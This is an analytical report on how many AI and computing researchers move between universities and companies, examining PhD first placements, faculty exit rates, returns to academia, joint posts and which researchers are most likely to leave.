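Leaving postdocs out has the opposite effect, making industry's lead look larger and more stable. The National Academies committee uses another table from the same survey, one that counts only graduates with definite jobs. In that table, industry's share rose from 68.8 percent in 2013 to 71.3 percent in 2023, while academia's fell from 23.6 to 21.6 percent. The number taking academic jobs still grew from 184 to 299, because there were many more graduates. In the AI Index, which counts postdocs as academics, industry's share of new AI PhDs rose from 56 to 72 percent over roughly the same decade. AI graduates may have moved towards companies while other computing graduates did not. Or part of the shift may have come from people who would once have taken postdocs, which the committee's figures don't count as jobs.

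Tenure-track posts made up 61 percent of the academic jobs that new computing PhDs had lined up in 2024, compared with 42 percent in NCSES's figures for science and engineering as a whole. Neither count of academic jobs includes postdocs.

### Three years after the degree

A count taken three years later avoids some of these problems, because most people who were looking for work have found it by then. Miserocchi and colleagues made such a count for people who published papers at computing conferences. Among those with PhDs, the share working in industry rose from 39 percent for 2005 graduates to 53 percent for 2020 graduates. The share at the six top technology firms rose from 5 to 11 percent, and the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26 to 15 percent.

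| Position three years after the PhD | 2005 graduates (%) | 2020 graduates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track post | 26 | 15 |
| Other academic post, including postdocs | 35 | 32 |
| Top technology firm | 5 | 11 |
| Other industry | 34 | 42 |

*The two "other" rows are the sector totals minus the rows above them.*

Academia's overall share fell from 61 to 47 percent, and tenure-track posts account for 11 of those 14 points. Among PhDs still in academia after three years, somewhat more than two in five of the 2005 graduates were on the tenure track, compared with fewer than one in three of the 2020 graduates.

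The six top firms more than doubled their share of new PhDs, and the ratio of tenure-track posts to jobs at these firms fell from about 5:1 to about 4:3. But other companies account for eight of the 14 percentage points that industry gained, and they employed almost four times as many of the 2020 graduates as the top firms did.

Some of the long decline may come from how the study selected people. Miserocchi and colleagues include anyone who published at one of their 89 conferences between 2000 and 2023, so a 2005 graduate had 18 years after the degree in which to qualify, while a 2020 graduate had three. Because people who stay in universities are more likely to keep publishing, the earlier classes probably contain too many academics compared with the later ones, which would exaggerate the fall. The size of this bias is hard to estimate, but it would have to be very large to produce the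 whole 14-point decline.

The level can't be compared directly with the first-placement figures either, because the sources cover different groups. Industry's share of the 2020 graduates is 53 percent in Miserocchi and colleagues' data, 60.4 percent in CRA's series and 70 percent in the AI Index. Miserocchi and colleagues cover published authors around the world, fewer than half of whom report having lived or worked in the United States. CRA covers American graduates whether or not they published, and the AI Index covers only AI specialists. The lower share in the first source therefore doesn't show that graduates moved back to universities in their first three years.

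These results also don't help determine whether 2024 was a turning point, because the last class in the data graduated in 2020 and reached its third year in 2023. People who finished in 2024 will reach their third year in 2027.

### The "brain drain" claim

Stanford HAI writes that industry's falling share and academia's rising share together challenge "the narrative that academia is experiencing an exodus of experts".

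These figures cover only people who have just finished a PhD, so they don't measure how many people who already work in universities are leaving. In 2024, 145 new AI PhDs entered academia, but universities could have lost the same number of professors to companies without changing the series. Testing the claim of an exodus requires the rates at which people leave university jobs.

In 2024, 145 new AI PhDs entered academia, the highest number in the series and twice the 2010 figure. Universities were therefore not short of new AI PhDs that year compared with their own past, but whether 145 was enough depends on how many posts they were trying to fill and how many students they had to teach. The earlier counts fit fairly well with the claim that companies leave universities with too few new AI researchers. Between 2010 and 2015 the number entering academia fell by 30, or about two-fifths, while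 the number entering industry hardly changed. However, the total also shrank, which company recruiting after graduation would not explain.

Judged by shares, there was still a brain drain in the same year, because companies took two new AI PhDs for every one who went to a university. Stanford HAI's highlight describes the recent growth as "reversing a decade-long trend" of new AI PhDs going mainly into industry, but only the destination of the additional graduates reversed.

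Some of the rise in academic placements may also be temporary. If AI PhDs followed the pattern of computing as a whole, a little under half of the additional academics in 2024 were postdocs, who will choose between universities and companies again within a few years.

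## How often do researchers already working in universities leave for companies?

About 3.4 percent of AI researchers at American universities left for employers outside higher education in 2021, up from 2.2 percent in about 2010. Akcigit and colleagues calculated these rates from linked payroll records covering 42,000 AI researchers. Professors probably left much less often. Among researchers aged 40 and over, the rate was 1.1 percent in 2021, and computing departments' reports for 2025 imply a rate of about 0.4 percent for full-time faculty.

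The figures differ mainly because they cover different people. The highest figure includes doctoral students who publish a paper and then take a company job when they graduate. The previous section counted these students as first placements.

### The payroll exit rate

An exit rate of 3.4 percent means that of every 1,000 AI researchers who worked at universities in the previous three quarters, 34 now earn most of their pay from employers outside higher education. Professors who move to another university or retire without taking another job don't count as exits, although those who retire still count in the denominator. People who later return to a university still count as exits.

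| Researchers in academia | Start of the data (2001) | About 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Under 40 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 40 and over | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

*Exit rate in percent, from Akcigit and colleagues.*

The overall rate rose by 57 percent between 2001 and 2010, mostly before companies began hiring for deep learning, and by another 55 percent after 2010. Akcigit and colleagues emphasise the later rise, which was larger in percentage points (1.2 compared with 0.8).

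Both increases start from a weak job market, so part of each is a recovery. The data begin during the dot-com crash, and exits fell again after the 2008 financial crisis, shortly before the 2010 figure. The data end in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the later boom in AI products drew more people out of universities.

The number of people leaving grew faster than the rate, because universities were employing more AI researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found about 8,200 AI researchers in academia around 2010 and 12,000 around 2020. Applying the exit rates to these headcounts gives roughly 180 departures a year at the start of the decade and 400 at the end. These estimates are rough because each headcount covers more than one year, which makes it too high for any single year. The headcounts also leave out many people, because the study could match only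 63 percent of author-paper pairs to a person in the payroll data.

About four in five of the academics who left were under 40. This estimate is inferred from the table, where the overall rate is an average of the two age groups' rates, weighted by group size. The rates imply that about 39 percent of academics were under 40 in 2010 and 42 percent in 2021. This small shift explains little of the rise after 2010, because the overall rate would still have reached about 3.2 percent without it.

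Even low yearly rates like these add up. If 3.4 percent of a group left every year and nobody returned, 29 percent would be gone after ten years. At 1.1 percent a year, the loss would be about 10 percent, and at 6.6 percent it would be half. That last calculation is misleading for researchers under 40, because they do not all face the same chance of leaving each year. Many of them are students, who have to leave their university job when they graduate.

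### How much of the rise comes from students?

Because publishing students on the payroll count as academics, a growing share of them could raise the exit rate even if nobody became more likely to leave. Suppose 10 percent of publishing students graduate into company jobs each year, and 1 percent of all other academics leave for companies. If students make up 13 percent of the academics in the data, the overall exit rate is 2.2 percent. If they make up 27 percent, it is 3.4 percent. That difference is as large as the increase the payroll study found.

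Some evidence suggests that the mix did shift in this direction. Average real pay for AI researchers in academia fell by 22 percent between 2001 and 2021, while pay for academic scientists in general fell by less than 1 percent. Akcigit and colleagues think AI researchers' pay probably fell because the field's growth brought in more PhD students and adjunct teachers, who earn less than professors. They don't publish separate exit rates for students and faculty, so the effect on the overall exit rate is uncertain.

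The age mix suggests it was limited. If the student share had doubled, as in the example, the share of academics under 40 should have risen by far more than three points, unless students had replaced young faculty and postdocs.

The exit rate would also rise if a larger share of students chose companies when they graduated, and there is better evidence for this. In Stanford HAI's figures, industry's share of new AI PhDs rose from 49 percent in 2010 to 69 percent in 2021, an increase of about two-fifths. Over the same years, the exit rate for researchers under 40 rose by half. If most of the young people leaving were new graduates, the shift in first jobs would explain most of that rise. The payroll and placement data would then largely reflect the same change, and adding them together as separate losses to universities would count many of the same people twice.

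Among researchers aged 40 and over, the share leaving each year rose from 0.8 percent in 2010 to 1.1 percent in 2021, or three more departures for every 1,000 people. New graduates can't explain this rise, since few people finish a PhD at that age. These figures are the payroll study's closest estimate of the rate for established academics, but the group also includes adjuncts and research staff, and some of those who left went to hospitals.

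### Professors who took company jobs, 2004 to 2018

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin searched online career profiles by hand for AI professors who had left tenured or tenure-track posts at North American universities for companies. They found more than 200 who had moved between 2004 and 2018. Roughly two-thirds had left their universities entirely, and the rest had kept a part-time post there.

The number of AI professors leaving for companies each year grew from a handful in the mid-2000s to about 40 in 2018. Carnegie Mellon University lost the most, and the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Washington also had among the most departures. All three have large AI faculties, so they would probably lose many professors even if their professors were no more likely to leave than those elsewhere.

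These are counts of departures, not rates, and the number of AI academics in the payroll data also grew, from about 6,000 around 2005 to 11,000 around 2015. The number of professors leaving grew faster, rising several times over, so the chance that an AI professor would leave almost certainly increased. The size of the increase is less certain because people who left in 2005 are harder to find in online profiles than people who left in 2018. Any early departures that Gofman and Jin missed would make the growth look steeper than it was.

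Gofman and Jin's count suggests that few of the exits in the payroll data involve professors. With 11,000 academics and an exit rate between 2.2 and 3.4 percent, around 250 to 350 people a year were leaving in the later 2010s. Gofman and Jin counted about 40 professors leaving in 2018, between a sixth and a ninth of that, even though they covered Canada and included professors who left only in part. The other leavers were presumably students, postdocs and research staff, along with some faculty whom a search of online profiles would miss. Researchers aged 40 and over would make up only about 60 of the yearly exits in the payroll data, much closer to Gofman and Jin's number.

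A single institution can lose far more than the average of 1 percent a year. In February 2015 the ride-hailing company Uber announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon. By May it had hired about 40 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, which builds robots under contract for government and companies. Uber wanted them to develop self-driving cars. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that six were principal investigators, who lead research projects, and 34 were engineers. Roughly a third of the centre's staff left, including its director. In September Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships.

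Most of these people were not professors, so a survey of faculty losses would record six departures at most. Payroll records would show more, but only for staff who had published and whose papers were mainly in AI. Even if all 40 qualified, they would have added less than half a percentage point to the national exit rate that year. It mattered more to the centre that they left together, because a department that loses one robotics professor can usually find a colleague to take over the students and grants, but when a whole team leaves, there may be nobody left who knows the projects.

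### What departments reported in 2025

According to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, the 109 departments and schools that answered the Taulbee Survey's question about faculty losses in 2025 reported losing 267 faculty members. Of these, 20 (7.5 percent) took non-academic posts.

That 7.5 percent is a share of the people who left, whereas an exit rate would be a share of everyone who could have left. The two can move in opposite directions. If 50 professors had retired in 2025 instead of 105, the same 20 departures would have made up 9.4 percent of losses, although nobody would have been more likely to join a company.

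CRA does not publish an exit rate, but its headcounts allow a rough estimate. In 2025, 110 units reported 5,233 faculty, excluding postdocs because the survey's question about losses does not cover them.

| Reason for loss | Faculty | Share of losses (%) | Approximate share of all faculty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 105 | 39.3 | 2.0 |
| Academic post elsewhere | 101 | 37.8 | 1.9 |
| Non-academic post | 20 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
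| Switched to part-time | 11 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Died | 5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Other or unknown | 25 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 267 | 100 | 5.1 |

*The last column divides each count by 5,233.*

The exit rate should be calculated from the previous year's faculty at the 109 units that reported losses, but that number is unlikely to differ enough from 5,233 to matter. Uncertainty about where some people went could affect the rate more. Professors who switched to part-time work may have done so to join a company, and some of those in the "other" and "unknown" rows may also have joined companies. If all these people did, the exit rate would be about 1.1 percent. A few of the 20 may instead have gone to government or nonprofit organisations, although CRA describes them all as departures to industry.

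Both rates are lower than the 1.4 percent that the same survey found in 2000–01, at the end of the internet boom. The responding departments have changed since then, but the difference between 64 people that year and 20 in 2025 is too large to be due to chance. Companies appear to have hired a larger share of computing faculty in 2000–01 than in the year before the 2025 survey.

That comparison covers all of computing, and AI professors may have left at a different rate. CRA's survey can't settle this because it does not break down losses by research area or rank. If a fifth of the faculty worked in AI, their exit rate could have been the same as the overall 0.4 percent, or as high as about 2 percent if all 20 professors who left were in AI.

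The 20 departures for non-academic posts came from 14 units, so almost nine in ten of the units that answered lost nobody this way. Ninety percent of units reported losing at least one faculty member for any reason. The median loss was two, and ten units lost between six and nine people. On these figures, a professor who left had most likely retired or gone to another university.

Faculty numbers also fell in 2025, but moves to companies would explain little of the drop. In the 89 units that CRA uses for trends, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6 percent in a year, associate professors 1.1 percent and full professors 5.4 percent, a total of about 160 people. It was the first time all three ranks had shrunk at once since the series began in 2020. Twenty non-academic departures across a larger set of units would explain no more than about an eighth of that loss.

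The drop is also hard to reconcile with the survey's other answers. Departments reported filling 360 tenure-track posts and losing 267 faculty of all kinds, so their numbers should have gone up. Some new hires may not have started yet, or some units may have left a rank blank on the form in 2025 that they had filled in the year before. There were still 20 percent more assistant professors and 25 percent more associate professors than in 2020.

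Companies can also take people whom universities were about to hire, and exit rates don't count them. Departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303. When CRA asked why posts of any rank had stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates had turned down offers (45 of 98 answers). A lack of suitable candidates accounted for another 21. The survey does not record where the candidates who declined went, and some will have accepted offers from other universities.

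### Departures to AI companies in 2026

The 2025 survey covered faculty who had left by that autumn, so it does not include a run of departures that attracted attention in 2026. In July, The Information, a technology news site, published a list of professors who had joined leading AI companies since January. An article by the Chinese journalist 张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, names four of them. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July. The physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March, on academic leave.

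Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply during the year. He is well placed to notice and may be right, but Berkeley's computing department is one of the most prominent in the country, and AI companies recruit hardest from such departments, so what he sees may not be typical of other universities.

Companies also hired professors from outside computing. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three economics professors since May, from Stanford, the University of Chicago and the University of Virginia, to study AI's effect on jobs. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) reports that Ben Levinstein, a University of Illinois philosopher who had been on leave at Anthropic, decided to give up his university post in the autumn to stay there. CRA's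 survey would not count any of the four because they did not work in computing departments. Nor would the payroll study, unless most of their papers were in AI. Companies could therefore be hiring many more professors while the exit rate of AI researchers stays the same.

In a broader count in 2026, *The Atlantic* found more than 80 current or former professors working at four AI companies. The total includes people regardless of when they left their university, so it can be large even if few professors have moved recently. It also includes people who still hold their university posts.

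If all 80 professors had left the 110 units in CRA's headcount in a single year, the exit rate would have been about 1.5 percent, close to the 1.4 percent of 2000–01. The yearly rate that their departures imply for computing faculty is lower, because some came from other departments and they presumably left over several years. But the 80 were at only four companies, so a full count of professors in industry would be higher.

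Four names on a list are even harder to interpret. They would be 0.4 percent of 1,000 AI professors, no higher than the rate for all computing faculty in 2025, but 4 percent of 100, which would be a serious problem. The right group to count depends on which professors one thinks the companies were trying to hire. If they wanted only a few dozen leading specialists in training large models, a handful of departures could remove much of that group from universities while barely changing the exit rate for AI professors as a whole.

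A list of names establishes the minimum number of people who left, and anyone can check who they were and where they went. It can also identify a particular loss that a rate would hide. According to 张, Koyejo had been supervising a doctoral student who developed Marin 32B, an open-source language model. Whether someone else at Stanford can take over that supervision matters more to the student than the national exit rate.

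A trend is much harder to get from such lists. Reporters find the people whose moves are announced, and announcements are more likely when the professor is famous or the subject is in the news. If newspapers pay more attention to departures in 2026 than they did in 2022, the lists will grow even if the number of departures doesn't. Gofman and Jin avoided part of this problem by applying one search method to all 15 years of their data. Showing from names alone that more professors were leaving in 2026 would require equally thorough lists for 2026 and earlier years.

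Lists also overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) names economist Chad Jones as one of two business professors who would be away from Stanford for the year. He may be the unnamed Stanford economist among the three whom Google and Anthropic hired.

Some of the people named may not have left their universities for good. Jain was on leave, and in July it was unclear whether Koyejo would go on teaching. Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International. A professor who began such a leave in autumn 2026 could wait until 2028 to decide whether to resign. Because CRA leaves out people on temporary leave, its figures for 2026 could stay low even if many professors were working at AI companies. The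 payroll method would count those professors as exits.

The terms that companies offer also affect how many researchers resign. Before ChatGPT, many corporate laboratories let established academics keep a part-time university post. Professors consulted for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether this had become rarer. If it has, some people who would once have held both jobs now have to choose, and those who choose the company resign from the university. Resignations would then rise even if the number of professors working for companies stayed the same.

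## How many people move from industry to academia, and what is the balance?

CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that computing departments in the United States and Canada hired 55 people from industry in 2025 and lost 20 faculty to non-academic posts. But among computing researchers more broadly, more people move from universities to companies than the reverse. In the career profiles that Miserocchi and colleagues collected, the ratio was about 2.3 to 1.

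CRA's figures mostly cover faculty, while the profiles also include postdocs, research staff and people without a PhD. Neither source specifically measures returns to academia.

### How many leavers go back?

In the payroll records, about 70 percent of the AI researchers who left American universities remained in industry within five years of leaving, according to Akcigit and colleagues. They don't report what happened to the other 30 percent, so the share who returned to a university could be anywhere from almost zero to 30 percent.

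Some of that 30 percent probably dropped out of the records. The data cover only wages from American employers, so they miss researchers who take jobs abroad. This could be common, since more than half of the AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 came from other countries. The data also miss contractors, because their fees aren't wages. Some academics leave to found companies, as Douglas Hanley did when he gave up a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to found an AI start-up, and such founders may be missing too, since those who draw no wage have no payroll record.

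Some of those who returned had never resigned. A year's leave at a better-paying company shows up in the payroll data as a departure and then a return. The return rate among people who gave up their university jobs is therefore probably below 30 percent, perhaps well below.

The share who return probably also differs a lot between groups, but Akcigit and colleagues give only one figure for everybody. Most leavers are under 40, and many are students who have just graduated. To come back after three years at a company, these graduates would have to win a postdoc or a faculty job in open competition, whereas a tenured professor on leave still has a job to return to.

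### Moves in both directions

Miserocchi and colleagues report how often people changed sector from one year to the next between 2000 and 2023. They follow each person from the highest degree onward, so their counts mostly leave out students taking a first job. Each observation is one person in one year, so multiplying the number of observations by the rates gives the approximate number of moves.

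| Employer in a given year | Observations | In the other sector a year later (%) | Approximate moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 469,132 | 5.90 | 27,700 to industry |
| Top technology firm | 108,822 | 0.56 | 600 to academia |
| Other company | 651,567 | 1.73 | 11,300 to academia |

Across all companies, about 1.6 percent of industry researchers moved to academia each year. Over more than two decades, researchers made 11,900 moves into academia and 27,700 out of it, a net flow of 15,800 towards industry.

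The imbalance was greatest at the six top firms. About 3,000 moves were from academia to those firms, five times as many as in the other direction. For other companies the ratio was about 2.2 to 1. But the top firms accounted for only about 15 percent of the net flow, because they employed far fewer of these researchers.

The profiles may undercount departures from universities. In about 14 percent of the university observations, the person was in neither sector a year later, compared with about 2 percent of the company observations. Some of these people were presumably between jobs, or had finished a postdoc and not updated their profiles. If many of them later joined companies, the true outflow to industry was larger. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found a net flow towards industry in their publication data.

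The 1.6 percent includes people moving into academia for the first time, so it is not a return rate, but it is a rough guide. If people who had recently left a university moved to academia at the same rate as everyone else in industry, fewer than 8 percent would do so within five years. For 30 percent to return in that time, the rate would have to be about 7 percent a year. Recent leavers may well be more likely to return than people who have spent their whole careers in companies, but a fourfold difference seems large. This is another reason to suspect that many of the missing 30 percent in the payroll study didn't go back to universities. The comparison is loose, because one source covers AI researchers in the United States and the other covers computing authors worldwide.

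Industry researchers who publish are more likely to move to academia. At companies outside the top six, publishing an AI paper in a given year was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of being in academia the next year, compared with an average chance of 1.7 percent. At the top six, publishing a computing paper outside AI was associated with the same increase, which nearly doubles the average chance there. These are correlations, and they may arise because universities prefer candidates with recent papers or because people who hope to return to academia make a point of publishing. If publishing itself improves the chance of a move, researchers whose employers discourage it will find it harder to return with each passing year.

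### Faculty hired from industry

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* uses data that departments gave CRA on where their new faculty came from. Industry's share of new hires fell from 13 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2022, and the report concludes that less "high-level AI talent" was moving from industry to academia. However, the figures cover all new faculty in computer science, computer engineering and information departments, although the report's highlights call them "new AI faculty".

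The same chapter gives the total number of hires and the number of faculty who left for non-academic posts, which together allow an estimate of the balance in each year.

| Year | Share of hires from industry (%) | Approximate hires from industry | Faculty lost to non-academic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13 | 114 | 34 |
| 2019 | 13 | 112 | 43 |
| 2020 | 11 | 84 | 33 |
| 2021 | 11 | 78 | 46 |
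| 2022 | 7 | 64 | 66 |
| 2025 | 13 | 55 reported, perhaps 92 | 20 |

*For 2018 to 2022, the third column multiplies the share by all new hires. The 2025 row comes from CRA, and the higher figure applies the same method to that year.*

Over the five years to 2022, departments hired roughly 450 people from industry and lost about 220 to non-academic jobs. Hires from industry fell by more than 40 percent from 2019 to 2022, while losses rose by half, to about 0.8 percent of all faculty. Rounding in the published shares could change each hiring estimate by about five people, so inflow and outflow were about equal in 2022.

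Industry's share of hires fell four points from 2021 to 2022, but about half of that fall reflects professors moving between universities, which doesn't change how many people come from companies. Departments hired 915 people in 2022, 205 more than in 2021, and about 150 of the additional hires came from other academic jobs. If total hiring had stayed at its 2021 level, the 64 people hired from industry in 2022 would have made up 9 percent of hires instead of 7.

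By 2025 the share was back to 13 percent, with industry supplying 55 of the 414 hires for whom departments reported a source. The recovery is less certain than it looks, because the departments that answer the survey change from year to year and because in 2025 CRA gave them formal definitions of each faculty role for the first time. Departments also gave a source for only about 60 percent of the 691 posts they reported filling that year. If industry supplied the same share of the rest, it accounted for about 92 hires in total.

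CRA says that 15 of the 55 people hired from industry became teaching professors and that most of the others became instructors or took other roles outside the tenure track. Its own figures for assistant professors contradict this. Departments reported the source for 218 assistant professors, of whom 82 had been postdocs, 74 came from other universities and 17 percent were new PhDs. The remaining 25 or so must have come from industry, because the four sources account for all 414 hires. Nearly half of the people hired from industry therefore seem to have become assistant professors, a tenure-track rank.

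Industry still supplied about a quarter of teaching professors, compared with 11 percent of assistant professors. If a department loses a research professor to a company and hires an engineer to teach programming, its headcount stays the same, but it has fewer people to supervise doctoral students.

### Did faculty inflow really exceed outflow?

In 2025, universities probably hired more people from industry than they lost to it. The Computing Research Association (CRA) includes postdocs in its hiring total but not in its losses, so the fairest comparison leaves them out. Universities hired about 40 people from industry as assistant and teaching professors alone, twice the 20 faculty who left for non-academic posts.

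The number of losses to companies could be too low, but to cancel the surplus of 20, more than half of the 36 people who went part-time or left for other or unknown reasons would need to have joined companies. Some people whom departments counted as retired may also have gone to companies. Geoffrey Hinton became an emeritus professor at Toronto when he joined Google in 2013, and a department could reasonably report a move like that as a retirement. If one in five of the 105 professors counted as retired in 2025 had taken a company job, the surplus would disappear. That share seems too high for computing professors in general, but nobody has checked.

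Departments gave no source for about two-fifths of their hires, so the true number hired from industry was probably above 40. The surplus covers computing as a whole, so AI professors could be leaving faster than departments replace them from industry, even while other areas of computing gain people.

A surplus also would not mean that the same people were coming back. The 55 could include someone who finished a PhD, worked at a company for a year and then became an assistant professor, or an engineer with 20 years in industry and no earlier academic job. A department that lost its best-known researcher to Google and hired two people from small software firms would show a net gain of one.

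### Why graduates go the other way

A department can gain more faculty from industry than it loses even when most of its students go to companies, because those students don't count as faculty losses. In 2025, American departments in CRA's survey reported hiring 35 more faculty from industry than they lost to non-academic jobs, while 935 of their new computing PhDs went to industry.

Whether academia gained or lost people that year therefore depends on whether doctoral students count as part of it. If they do, the departments had a net loss of about 900 people. If students join a sector only when they take their first job, those 935 people don't count as a loss, and the departments gained slightly more faculty than they lost. The payroll study falls between the two because it counts some students as academics.

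Career profiles suggest that first jobs contributed more to industry's lead over academia than later moves did. Miserocchi and colleagues find that 54 percent of the researchers in their sample of about 148,000 were in industry in the year after their highest degree, and 34 percent were in academia. That is about 80,500 people in companies and 50,900 in universities, a difference of 29,600. Later moves produced a net flow to industry of 15,800, about half as large. The comparison isn't exact, because the sample includes people with only a bachelor's or master's degree, and some of the first jobs date from before 2000, when the count of later moves begins.

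Graduates' first jobs also help explain how departments can recruit from companies. So many graduates have gone into industry that a university can hire dozens of them in a year while the great majority stay in industry.

### When would the two flows balance?

The two sectors differ in size, so their exit rates alone don't give the balance. The calculation is:

net flow to industry = (exit rate × researchers in academia) − (rate of moves to academia × researchers in industry)

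Among 1,000 AI researchers, the split that Akcigit and colleagues found in 2019 would put 320 in academia and 680 in industry. At the 2021 exit rate of 3.4 percent, about 11 of the academics would leave for industry in a year. If 1.6 percent of the industry researchers moved to academia, about 11 people would also move the other way. The net flow would then be zero, even though an academic would be more than twice as likely to change sector as an industry researcher.

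The 1.6 percent is an assumption, because Akcigit and colleagues don't publish a rate for moves into academia. If the real rate were 1 percent, about seven people would arrive and universities would lose four on balance. At 2.5 percent, 17 would arrive and universities would gain six.

The assumed rate is almost the same as the one in the career profiles, but this doesn't show that the flows balance, because the exit rate in the profiles is higher, at 5.9 percent. If both of the profiles' rates applied to the same 1,000 researchers, 19 people would leave academia and 11 would enter it. The flows appear equal only if one combines the exit rate from the American payroll data with the rate of moves back from a worldwide sample.

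Based on the payroll figures, the share of industry researchers who would have to move to academia each year to balance the flows has changed little. It was about 1.5 percent in 2001, when 48 percent of AI researchers were in industry and the exit rate was 1.4 percent, and about the same around 2010. For the latest years it is 1.6 percent using the 2019 split, or 1.8 percent using the study's headcounts for around 2020. The exit rate more than doubled over this period, but industry also grew so much that each percentage point of its researchers represented many more people. We therefore can't conclude from the rising exit rate alone that the net flow grew. That also depends on how the rate of moves into academia changed, which the payroll study doesn't report.

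The people moving each way would also differ. Judging by the exit rates for the two age groups, about nine of the 11 leavers in the example would be under 40. At most three of the 11 would return within five years, assuming everyone missing from industry in the payroll study had gone back to academia. If the yearly flows stayed the same, most of the 11 arrivals would have to be longer-term industry researchers or people new to academic work. Universities could therefore keep their numbers steady even if most of the young researchers who leave don't return.

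### Leave, joint posts and second jobs

Some researchers work in both sectors at once. Yann LeCun, for instance, went part-time at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory. About a third of the professors in Gofman and Jin's count also kept a part-time university post.

Akcigit and colleagues counted researchers whose highest-paying job was at a university but who also earned wages from an employer outside higher education.

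| Group | 2001–2016 (%) | 2017–2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in academia | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Researchers in all fields | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Everyone working mainly in higher education | 12.6 | 12.8 |

*Share with a second job outside higher education.*

The rise from 9.9 to 11.5 percent is modest, but the other groups hardly changed, so it isn't part of a general increase in second jobs at universities. The share of AI researchers' earnings from second jobs also rose, from 6.3 to 7.6 percent, while for researchers in all fields it stayed at about 5 percent. The data included roughly 12,000 AI academics around 2020, and 11.5 percent of them would be nearly 1,400 people, more than three times the estimated number who left for industry each year.

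Not all of these second jobs are at AI companies; the employer could be a hospital, a bank or a shop. A doctoral student who starts a summer internship in June could also count, because the university may still pay more than the internship in that quarter. If students became a larger part of the AI group, as the fall in average pay suggests, internships may explain some of the increase. The study compares a 16-year average with a five-year one, so it can't show when the rise began.

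The figures miss other arrangements, such as professors advising companies as contractors, which the data don't record as second jobs. Akcigit and colleagues therefore think they have undercounted. If company pay rises above university pay, a second job can also be counted as an exit, even if the person divides their week as before.

Joint posts let universities keep part of a researcher's time, including for teaching and training graduate students. Professors disagreed in Fortune about whether such posts had become rarer. Anasse Bari of New York University believes they have, because competition for talent is so intense. The payroll data end in 2021, so they can't settle the disagreement.

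Academics on leave can return to their universities more easily than those who have resigned, but they may not come back. Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez says academics would ideally go to industry, learn how things work there and bring that knowledge back to their students, but he expects this cycle to break down. 张 reports that Gonzalez predicts most of his colleagues on leave at AI laboratories will stay there. He says it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

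His prediction is plausible, but the payroll study's 70 percent is weak evidence for it. That figure mostly describes younger people who had no permanent post waiting for them. Professors on leave can return to a secure job, and many may have chosen leave over resignation to keep that option. The figure also covers departures up to 2021, before the current competition for AI researchers. A fair test of the prediction would follow everyone who went on leave in a given year and record where they worked after the leave ended. Neither CRA nor the payroll study publishes such a count.

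## Which researchers move, and to which employers?

AI researchers are more likely to leave universities for companies if they specialize in deep learning, have highly cited papers or are early in their careers. Among researchers under 40 who left American universities after 2017, a growing share went to large, long-established firms. There is much less evidence on sex and country of birth, because the best figures cover everyone who works in a sector, not just those who moved. Such figures could change even if the mix of people leaving universities stayed the same. For example, the company workforce could get younger because older staff retired.

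### Deep learning and citations

Jurowetzki and colleagues looked for traits that predicted a move among the 60,701 authors in their publication data. They identified 4,751 authors, about 8 percent, who had moved from academia to industry. That share covers up to two decades of each career, so it isn't comparable with the yearly exit rates in the payroll study.

Some researchers had much longer than others in which to move. By 2020, a researcher who first published in 2002 had had 18 years, while one who started in 2014 had had six. A simple comparison of switchers with everyone else would therefore mislead. Jurowetzki and colleagues used survival regression, a method that medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live. It compares the people who move at each point in time with everyone who could still have moved. Researchers still in academia when the data end count as stayers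 up to that point, with no assumption about what they do next.

They used a common version called the Cox model, which has roughly this form:

chance of moving at time t = baseline chance at time t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is one of the researcher's traits, and each b is a weight estimated from the data. The baseline can rise and fall in any pattern, but a trait multiplies it by the same factor at all times. If the factor for deep learning were 1.5, a deep-learning researcher would have a 3 percent chance of moving in a year when the baseline was 2 percent, and a 1.5 percent chance when it was 1 percent.

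The model included work on deep learning, citations, sex, seniority and number of papers. Deep learning and a higher average citation impact both strongly predicted a move to industry. Because the model accounted for seniority, the deep-learning result doesn't simply reflect a new field with many young researchers. Everyone in the sample published on AI, so the result also isn't a difference between AI and the rest of computing.

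Treating the factor as constant is harder to defend. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies then wanted deep-learning specialists far more than they had in 2005. A single factor averages over the years before and after the contest, so it probably understates how much the specialism mattered afterwards.

University rank also seems to matter. The top five universities accounted for about 25 percent of the moves to industry, but how their exit rate compares with that of other universities depends on their share of academic AI researchers. If they employed 10 percent of those researchers, their staff left about three times as often as staff elsewhere, but if they employed 25 percent, the rates were the same.

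### Young, highly cited researchers

Jurowetzki and Hain studied the question again with two other colleagues in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), using OpenAlex, an open index of academic papers. They found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, particularly to the major technology firms.

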